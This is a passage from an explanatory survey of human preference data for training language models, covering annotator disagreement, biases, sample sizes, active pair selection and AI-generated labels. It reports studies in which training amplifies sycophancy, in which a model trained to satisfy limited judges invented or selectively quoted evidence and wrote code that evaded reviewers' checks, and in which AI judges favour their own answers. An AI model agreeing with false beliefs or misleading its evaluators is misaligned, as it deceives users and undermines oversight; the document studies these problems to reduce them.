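Some disagreements come from mistakes, as when one annotator misses a false claim that another notices, but others persist however carefully people read. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disagreements in two datasets and found that many concerned formatting, personal taste or refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Majority voting can correct occasional mistakes, but when tastes differ it shows only which group is larger.

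The PRISM dataset shows differences in taste most clearly. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the responses. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the four. Random choice would give 25%, so people shared some preferences but still often disagreed.

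The rankings also depended on who was asked and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversations, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were very noisy. Groups also discussed different topics, but people disagreed even when they had asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists.

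These differences affect who benefits from a model. Kirk and colleagues simulated choosing a model by the average ratings of 100 people. Compared with models chosen by a representative sample, those chosen by 100 white people tended to suit the whole population better but non-white participants less well. The participants were all English-speaking online workers, so the full range of tastes is probably wider.

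People can also be inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that when the typical PRISM participant rated responses to two similar prompts, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 more than half the time. Some of these gaps may be justified because the prompts were not identical, but not every PRISM rating should be treated as a settled personal value. One way to separate taste from error is to ask people the same question again later, and once more after showing them any factual mistakes, since a preference that stays the same both times is probably taste.

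### Length, formatting, position and tone

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a method similar to Arena's style control to estimate how much each of 29 properties changed a response's chance of winning in about 5,200 Arena votes. GPT-4-Turbo rated most of the properties, such as friendliness and factual errors, while length was measured by word count.

People favored length more than any other property in casual conversation and discussions of values. Length was also among the top three properties for knowledge questions, and both length and good formatting were among the top three for advice.

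People were not very sensitive to errors when choosing between responses. With everything else equal, the response with fewer severe errors won 63% of the time. Having fewer moderate errors raised the chance of winning only to 52%, and having fewer minor ones made no difference (49%). As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo chose the response with fewer severe errors 76% of the time. This comparison is biased in GPT-4-Turbo's favor because it had also identified the errors, so its choices were partly checked against its own judgments.

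In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, but longer responses still scored higher, as did responses that contained numbered points or ended with a question. Together, the features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so style was a small part of what people cared about.

Position can also bias judges. Arena found that voters favored the answer on the left in battles that began in direct chat. Showing the responses in random order keeps this bias from favoring one model, but it still adds noise to the votes. If people choose the left response regardless of its content 10% of the time, randomizing the order makes those votes random between the two models, which is equivalent to an attentiveness of 0.9.

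A confident tone can hide a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues found that people clearly disliked responses that admitted their limits, even though such an admission may be the most honest answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. These studies show the direction of the bias more clearly than its size. Responses that sound confident are often correct, so measuring the effect of tone requires comparing the same claims written in different tones.

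### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues studied whether people also prefer responses that agree with them. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF using 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. No feature had an effect of more than about six percentage points on a response's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, but people also favored truthful responses. The statistical method pulls uncertain effects towards zero, so the real effects may be somewhat larger.

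Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to judge how strongly each response in three datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column of the table shows how often the more agreeable response won when the two responses differed in agreement.

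| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Wins for the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference for agreeable responses was harmless. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim but only 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. In Arena votes, however, the margin for such invalid claims was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries, it was slightly negative.

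One possible explanation is that Arena visitors judge answers to their own questions, so a person with a mistaken belief may reward a response that repeats it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that agreement bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses. The Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their users, models and instructions. A proper test would have the original users and other people label the same pairs.

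### How training enlarges a small bias

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Shapira and colleagues show how a slight preference for agreement among labelers can become a strong one in the trained model. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time. If labelers choose the agreeing response 55% of the time, that response scores about 0.20 higher than the alternative. Full optimization with $\beta$ at 0.1, as in the example of strained annotators, then raises the model's agreement rate to 65%.

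The effect is much smaller if the starting model is already sure of the facts. If it agrees only 0.1% of the time before training, the same training raises the rate to about 0.7%.

The strength of people's preferences also matters. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs and 10% of the time in a tenth, where the agreement is obviously absurd. On average they choose agreement slightly more than half the time, but the stronger preference in the tenth pair outweighs the other nine, so the average score favors correction. Light training would therefore make the model less sycophantic, though heavier training could reverse this if a few agreeing responses had exceptionally high scores.

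Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less common on the rest. Training on preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy where the reward model scores good corrections above agreement. In the GPT-4o episode, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have increased sycophancy.

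### When a wrong answer is more convincing

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people prefer a correction to a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two responses to each, one that corrected the misconception and explained the error, and one that argued for it. To make the false response persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false response higher than the correction 45% of the time.

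Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether training on human preferences makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They recruited 35 people to judge answers about long stories and 10 students to judge computer programs, and paid them more for correct decisions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and judges had three minutes for each answer about a story or ten minutes for each program. The table compares the judges' performance on answers written before and after the model's training.

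| Task | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely improved the answers, but people accepted them more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance. The trained model reportedly invented evidence or quoted it selectively. Its programs were harder to read and avoided the mistakes people usually checked for.

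Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on the explanation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut the stories to 482 tokens, and that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer from what remained. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

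They repeated the training with Arena votes, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but left information missing again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although training no longer reduced it. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues responded that they had limited the information deliberately, because real judges can't check everything either.

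The human results still show that people can be fooled by a model trained to satisfy a judge who can't check its answers, but they don't establish that ordinary training has this effect when the model and the judge have the information they need.

The distinction will matter more as models take on work that their judges don't understand. Suppose a correct answer deserves a score 2 points higher than a wrong one, but the wrong answer is better written, which is worth 0.6 points. An expert who recognizes the full difference in correctness chooses the right answer with probability $\sigma(2 - 0.6)$, or 80%. Someone who recognizes only a tenth of it does so with probability $\sigma(0.2 - 0.6)$, or 40%. The two care equally about correctness and are equally influenced by style, but the second can't see most of what makes the answer correct.

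Some people can compensate by asking questions. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), many successful participants caught a model's errors by questioning it until it contradicted itself. The paper warns that this would not work if the model's false account were consistent.

### Why more judges don't help

Suppose 60% of judges share a bias that leads them to choose the wrong answer to a question, and the other 40% choose correctly. A developer picks judges at random and accepts the majority's decision. The table compares this question with one on which only 40% share the bias.

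| Judges | Majority wrong when 60% share the bias | Majority wrong when 40% share it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Adding judges makes the result reflect the majority's preference more reliably, whether or not the majority is right. Collecting more labels for a reward model likewise makes the developer surer of what most people prefer.

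Checking agreement doesn't reveal a bias that most judges share, because the labels look more reliable as more judges share it. When 60% share the bias, two judges agree only 52% of the time, which might prompt a closer look. When 90% share it, almost all the judges are wrong, but two of them agree 82% of the time, more often than the annotators in *TaP*.

### What it takes to correct a bias

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove agreement bias, because a choice between two responses doesn't show whether the person valued the truth or the agreement. This is true of collecting more labels of the same kind, but developers can also collect different information or change who provides the labels.

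If a developer can measure a bias, it may be possible to subtract it. Style control does this for length and formatting, but it also needs a way to tell how much of the preference for longer answers is deserved. Correcting for agreement is harder because the developer has to know when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from every response that agrees with a false belief:

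$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right).$$

Each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses of that kind. In the earlier example, in which agreeing responses score 0.20 higher, the penalty is 0.20 and the trained model agrees 20% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty removes only the increase, so a model that was already sycophantic stays that way. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training might favor agreeing responses that the detector misses, such as those that endorse a false belief indirectly. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

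Sharma and colleagues tried a simpler correction, adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the reward model scored it. The responses it selected were more truthful. But even an ideal judge can choose only from the answers available. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. The best-scoring response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model, and still about 25% of the time with a hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth.

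Better instructions might reduce bias during annotation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have judged differently because the dataset's design drew attention to people's values. To confirm this, researchers would have to give similar annotators different instructions for judging the same pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend rebalancing datasets so that responses agreeing with the user aren't preferred too often when the user needs correcting, which again requires someone to determine which claims are false.

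Experts can supply that knowledge if they have enough time and work within their field. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or other quantitative social scientists with PhDs used the same criteria to assess 280 pieces of AI-assisted research. Their average kappa was 0.67, so even specialists with shared criteria disagreed fairly often. When they do agree, they may still share a bias common to their profession. To detect that, a developer needs some questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as programming problems with thorough tests.

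*LLM Wardens* (2026) describes proposals for evaluating work that is beyond the ability of any available expert. One model could criticize another's work, or two models could argue opposite sides before a human judge. These methods could expose errors the judge would have missed, but the judge still has to recognize which criticism is sound.

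## How many comparisons are needed and which to ask for

Small leads take many votes to confirm. On Arena's scale, a model that is 10 points ahead of another should win 51.4% of their battles and lose 48.6%. After $n$ votes, the 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96 \times 0.5/\sqrt{n}$ on each side of the observed win rate. To exclude a tie, this margin must be smaller than the lead over 50%:

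$$n > \left(\frac{0.98}{p - 0.5}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.0144}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}600.$$

Even 4,600 votes would be enough to confirm the lead only about half the time, because the observed lead is as likely to fall below the true lead as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes roughly twice as many votes.

| True lead | Expected win rate | Votes for an even chance of excluding a tie | Votes for an 80% chance |
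|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,600 | 38,000 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 180 | 380 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 45 | 90 |

Halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. Ties reduce that number. If 30% of votes were ties, about 3,200 votes would be enough instead of 4,600.

### More models, languages and tasks

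Testing each pair of models separately quickly becomes impractical as models are added, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by placing all the models on a common scale, so results against shared opponents also help compare two models. If the models are about equally strong and every pair meets equally often, the total number of votes needed grows in proportion to the number of models minus one. The next table shows the totals needed for a 50% chance of ruling out a tie when one model leads another by 10 points.

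| Models | Pairs | Votes if each pair is tested separately | Votes with a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 45 | 209,000 | 42,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 23 million | 460,000 |
| 339 | 57,291 | 266 million | 1.6 million |

Arena's text leaderboard had 339 models and 5.8 million votes in April 2026, enough votes overall to detect leads of this size. But the votes are spread unevenly, and a new model with 3,000 votes still has a margin of error of about 12 points. Mismatched models also raise the number of votes needed, because a battle with odds of 10 to 1 carries only a third as much information about the gap between two models as an even one. Adding models without adding votes makes every score less certain, as Chiang and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

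A separate leaderboard for a language or task needs its own votes. With the votes Arena had in January 2024, a leaderboard for any language except English and Chinese would have had fewer than 200 votes per model, too few to detect a lead smaller than about 70 points.

Combining categories greatly increases the number of votes needed. A developer who wants to rank ten models separately in ten languages needs about 420,000 votes, and can also sort the same votes by occupation. A separate ranking for every combination of ten languages and eight occupations would take 3.3 million votes. Even if two models were equally good in all 80 combinations, about four of the comparisons between them would show a statistically significant difference by chance.

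### Sorting without asking about every pair

If people always gave the correct answer, even fewer comparisons would be enough to rank responses. Suppose seven poems are already ranked and an eighth arrives. A judge compares it with the fourth, then with the second if it is better or the sixth if it is worse. A third comparison settles its place. Each answer halves the number of possible places, so sorting $n$ items takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons instead of the $n(n-1)/2$ needed to compare every pair. For 100 poems, this method takes at most 573 comparisons instead of 4,950.

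People sometimes answer incorrectly, and one early mistake puts a poem in the wrong half of the list, where later comparisons can't correct it. Placing a poem among 100 others takes about seven comparisons. If each answer is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 48% of the time. The last few comparisons are also the hardest, because they involve poems of similar quality.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compares ways of choosing pairs. A method based on sorting did much worse than the alternatives. Swiss tournaments, a format from chess in which each round pairs players with similar scores, did better. In this format, a player who loses an early game by bad luck can recover in later rounds.

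### Choosing the next question

A Swiss tournament is a simple kind of active selection, in which earlier answers determine the next question. The general procedure starts with a few random comparisons and fits scores to them. It then estimates how informative each possible question would be, asks the most informative one, and refits the scores, repeating this cycle until the budget runs out.

Estimating how useful a comparison will be is the difficult part. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos multiply the predicted chances of the two possible answers, which favors pairs predicted to be close. The product is 0.25 when each response has a 50% chance of winning, 0.09 when one has a 90% chance, and about 0.01 when one has a 99% chance.

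They tested this rule, which they call Swiss InfoGain, on 100 simulated items with known values, using a formula in place of human judges. A complete round-robin of 4,950 comparisons produced scores with a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. Swiss InfoGain did better, but the paper is inconsistent about how many comparisons it used. One passage implies about 550, and another gives just under 2,500. The second figure fits the paper's later calculations, in which a Bradley–Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain. The published fitting algorithm stops after 20 small steps, which may have made the Bradley–Terry scores less accurate when there were few comparisons. With more than about 15,000 comparisons, the round-robin was best.

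Predicted odds near 50% can also mean that two responses are equally good, in which case another vote teaches nothing. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore look at the confidence interval for each gap. They ask about the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it no longer included zero. Here is an example with four pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Confidence interval | Shrinkage still required |
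|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | None |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.9 | −1.9 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 | None |

Many earlier methods would ask about pair 1 because it has the widest interval, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 2. They analyze an artificial case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a tiny gap $\epsilon$ and the others have a gap of 1. They prove that the number of labels grows as $d/\epsilon^2$ if the method chooses by width, but as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ under their rule. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also report better results than existing methods on real preference datasets.

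### Efficient exploration for language models

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used another measure of usefulness to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values. Gemma wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the system chose the pair for which the networks disagreed most about the probable winner. After every 64 choices, the system updated the reward model and Gemma, so the next responses came from a slightly better model.

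In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral". A rule based only on odds near 50% could have chosen the least useful pair.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched a standard one trained on 200,000. Selection explains only part of the gain, because the new system also kept updating both models, while the standard one collected all its comparisons from the original Gemma before training began. Asghari and colleagues also tested continual updating with randomly chosen pairs and found that updating and selection each helped substantially. Earlier systems with continual updating tended to collapse after a while, but the researchers prevented this in theirs by adding a small positive amount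 to every training signal.

All the choices came from a simulator, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It turned scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so its answers fitted the assumptions of the system it was training. The same simulator was also used to evaluate the final models. The tenfold saving therefore shows how quickly the system learned the simulator's preferences, and it could be smaller with people who tire, overlook errors or disagree.

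### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between trying unfamiliar machines and using the one that has paid best so far. In a dueling bandit problem, the gambler chooses two options each turn and learns only which one won. The steps are the same as in active selection, but the usual aim is to lose as little as possible along the way, so a good method soon stops choosing options that are probably bad.

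One such method is double Thompson sampling. Suppose three poems have estimated scores of 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, and the second score is very uncertain. The method draws a plausible score for each poem and picks the poem with the highest score, then draws new scores to pick a poem to compare it with. The first draw might give 1.1, 0.5 and −0.9, and the second 0.9, 1.3 and −1.1, so the method would ask for a comparison of the first two poems. The third poem is almost never selected because its drawn score is rarely the highest.

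This suits a chatbot that learns from its users, since they rarely see bad responses. It may be less suitable for building a training dataset, according to the results of *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which compared several selection methods. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt, each method picked two answers, and a language model labelled them. The researchers then used the labels to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in points out of 100.

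| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain result | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always the same large and small model | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling found good answers, but comparing two good answers gave DPO little to learn from. The two methods designed to find pairs with a large gap in quality, both new in this paper, did much better. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

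These results are compatible with the advice to ask about close pairs because the purposes differ. Close pairs help determine which of two responses is better, while DPO needs examples of what to do more and less often, and a large gap makes those examples clearer. The advantage of a large gap also depended on the training method. Random pairs did very well with two alternatives to DPO, but only when there were many pairs.

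Another test, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent benefit from selection. It used AI judges to train models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its selection method first chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. This did not reliably raise the win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Selection did make training more stable for one small model. When that model was trained for harmlessness, random pairs lowered its average score on general tests by 10 to 12 points because some runs failed badly, while selection kept the score almost unchanged.

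Oh and colleagues also favored large gaps, so their conflict with Melikidze and colleagues must have another explanation. It may be due to where the answers came from. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, both answers came from the model being trained, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from strong and weak models. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't rule out gains from other methods.

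### Using response time

Response times can indicate the strength of a preference. Psychologists often describe a choice as a gradual accumulation of noisy evidence, which ends when the evidence for one option reaches a threshold. If one option is much better, the evidence reaches the threshold quickly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a version of this model that gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley–Terry formula and also predicts the average time to decide. The next table applies this version to several gaps between options, leaving out reading time.

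| Gap between scores | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time, relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.95 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

As the gap grows from 3 to 6, choices barely change, but decision time falls by almost half. Decision times are therefore most informative when preferences are strong, where choices reveal little about strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reached the same conclusion for a bandit method.

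Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple reward models, the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, but grows much more slowly when response times are added. In their experiments, adding response times also made reward models more accurate, including on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. However, they simulated all the choices and response times using the same theory that their method assumes.

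Real response times have been less useful than simulated ones. In simulations, *ResponseRank* matched the standard method with 61–83% of the data. But when it was tried on text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, their response times did not improve the reward model. The workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have hidden the time they spent deciding. Long responses also take longer to read and judge, even when the preference is strong.

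### Drawbacks of choosing the questions

Close pairs are often the most informative for ranking, but they are the hardest to judge. In the response-time model, deciding a near-tie takes about 1.7 times as long as deciding a pair with a gap of 3. An annotator who sees only close pairs may also tire sooner. If average attentiveness fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the developer would need about 65% more labels, which would cancel out the savings from a method that otherwise needed 40% fewer. The selection experiments used simulators and AI judges, which don't tire, so they can't show whether close pairs tire annotators sooner.

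Close pairs also make quality checks harder. Two careful people will often disagree about them, so a low agreement rate is no longer a sign of carelessness. If annotators keep missing an important error, the pair may look close, and the method may keep selecting it even though their answers don't show which response is better.

Data selected for one purpose can be poor for another. The method in the last row of the table from *ActiveUltraFeedback* always pairs a 32-billion-parameter model with a 0.6-billion-parameter one and assumes the larger model's answer is better. It required no labels and produced the best fine-tuned model, but the same data produced by far the worst reward model, probably because the answers were too uniform. A test set of close pairs would also be misleading, since it would make any reward model look less accurate than it is on ordinary pairs.

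Active selection also complicates the statistics because it uses earlier answers to choose questions, while the confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun use are strictly valid only if the choice did not depend on those answers. Weights like Arena's can correct some later estimates, but not for pairs that had no chance of being selected.

Finally, annotators may have to wait while the system refits its scores. With batches of 64, collecting 100,000 labels takes more than 1,500 updates, and a one-minute pause after each would add 26 hours. If a vendor delivers the labels in six weekly batches, the system can update only five times before the last batch. Larger batches reduce the waiting, but the later questions in each batch rely on outdated scores. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes "lazy updates" to reduce the workload for annotators. Random pairs avoid the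 problem because a developer can prepare them all in advance.

### What more labels add

Additional labels improve a reward model by less and less, but how quickly the gains shrink depends on which pairs the developer collects. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, the first 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs produced most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the whole dataset without active selection. Reward models trained on random pairs also did fairly well, which suggests that variety matters more for them than large gaps in quality.

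Asghari and colleagues summarize their results with a curve for the trained model's win rate against the original:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each training method. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in labels shrinks the gap between the win rate and 100% by the same proportion. If the first tenfold increase raises the win rate from 60% to 70%, the next raises it to 77.5%. A method with a larger $b$ gains more from each tenfold increase, so its advantage grows with the size of the dataset.

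The researchers extend these curves to predict that a million labels would improve their system as much as a billion would improve the standard one. This thousandfold reduction in labels is much less certain than the tenfold one they observed, because a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as they tested. They also cite earlier research in which standard training gained very little from much larger sets of preference labels.

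A developer can also spend the budget on several labels for each pair. *ResponseRank* used the agreement among four annotators to measure how strong each preference was. This raised the reward model's score on a test of new prompts by 3 points, and the method matched the standard one with about 30% fewer pairs. That saves money for a developer that already buys four labels per pair, but one that buys a single label per pair would have to buy 2.8 times as many labels.

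Gains in a reward model's test scores may not fully carry over to the final language model. Zhao and Jun leave open how much of the gain carries over, and therefore which questions a developer should ask to improve the language model.

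## AI labels and observed behaviour as substitutes

Developers use AI labels and observed behaviour to reduce the number of choices they ask people to make. Language models can compare responses without fatigue, and software can record what people do without interrupting them.

### How a model produces a label

To get an AI label for the two goldfish poems, a developer sends both to a language model that acts as the judge. The prompts in *RLTHF* describe the task, list criteria such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and present the answers as Response A and Response B. They may also include a few worked examples. The judge writes a short reason and then names A or B, and it must choose one even if they seem equal. A program stores the result in the same form as a human label, so developers can train on it the same way.

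Lambert estimates that an AI preference label costs less than a cent, against $1 or more for one from a person. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recorded both prices for a simpler task, deciding whether a German TikTok comment was hostile to immigrants. Crowd workers cost 8.3 cents per comment and GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. The typical comment had only 14 words, so judging a pair of long responses would cost more with either.

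AI judges have biases, some of which they share with people. They tend to favor longer answers, and they can favor whichever answer comes first. A developer can detect this order bias by asking twice, with the answers swapped the second time. If the judge picks the first answer shown both times, its two choices conflict, and the developer can discard the label or record a tie.

An AI judge may also favor its own writing. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people choose those same responses. If people chose a model's answers in 30% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 51%. Some of this preference may be deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that much self-preference reflects better answers, but that it does harm where the judge makes mistakes.

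A single AI judge also repeats its mistakes throughout a dataset. Human annotators overlook different things, so some of their errors cancel out, but using one model is more like having one person label the whole dataset without getting tired.

### AI labels tested against human ones

Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on either AI or human labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

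GPT-5.2's labels had an advantage only when the model answered the same two questions as the crowd workers: whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively. When it made one overall judgment instead, it labelled 30% of comments hostile rather than 22%. People had trouble with the single question too, and in a pilot their agreement was only slightly better than chance. This was a classification task, however, and a judge choosing the better of two poems has no written definition to apply.

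*RLTHF* directly compares AI and human preference labels. GPT-4o labelled two public datasets, HH-RLHF and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on those labels and another on human labels, then measured how often each copy's answers beat those of the same model before preference training. On HH-RLHF, the copy trained on AI labels won 49.2% of the time, which was no measurable improvement, while the copy trained on human labels won 55.7%. On TL;DR, the figures were 59.2% and 60.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 4,000 test prompts.

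Some of the human labels in this comparison had been reversed. The researchers considered both datasets noisy, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Training on the original labels gave win rates of 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR, too close to the results for AI labels to tell apart. Human labels were clearly better on HH-RLHF only after this correction.

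AI labels did worse in a test by Chang and colleagues, who asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict which of two chatbot answers a particular person had preferred. It was right in 53% of 695 comparisons, a result that could have come from guessing. The answers came from widely used models and rarely contained errors a newcomer to the topic would notice, so the choices probably depended on personal taste or were partly arbitrary. An AI judge that can predict what most people would choose may still be nearly useless for predicting one person's choice.

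### Correcting only the doubtful labels

*RLTHF* (Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback) uses GPT-4o to label every pair and asks people only about the labels that are probably wrong. It finds these by training a reward model on the AI labels and scoring the same pairs with it. The reward model learns the patterns that most of its training labels follow, so a label conflicts with those patterns when the reward model gives the higher score to the response GPT-4o rejected.

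The researchers sort the pairs by the score of the response GPT-4o chose minus the score of the other. Here is how the method might treat four pairs:

| Score gap | What it suggests | What happens to the label |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | The label fits the pattern | Kept |
| +0.3 | The reward model sees little difference | Often left out of the next round |
| −0.5 | The label may be wrong | A person checks it |
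| −3 | The label is very probably wrong | Reversed without asking anyone |

The researchers then trained a new reward model, giving the corrected labels four times the weight of the others. The corrections changed how the model ranked the remaining pairs, which made other mistakes visible. To save effort, the researchers worked on a random quarter of each dataset. Each round used human labels for 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole. After about six rounds on HH-RLHF and seven on TL;DR, they used the latest reward model to label the full dataset.

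HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so having humans label 6% of them requires about 9,700 labels. At $1 each, these would cost $9,700, compared with $161,000 for the full set. In a trial that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds with human corrections raised accuracy on test pairs from 75.0% to 87.7%, while five rounds without them raised it only to 75.7%.

The table shows the win rates after training on each set of labels.

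| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people correcting random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with people correcting 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after a reward model reversed 20–25% | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than full human labelling on both datasets, but its leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the corrected human labels are borderline, since chance can produce a gap of about two points. Its advantage over random corrections on HH-RLHF is much clearer.

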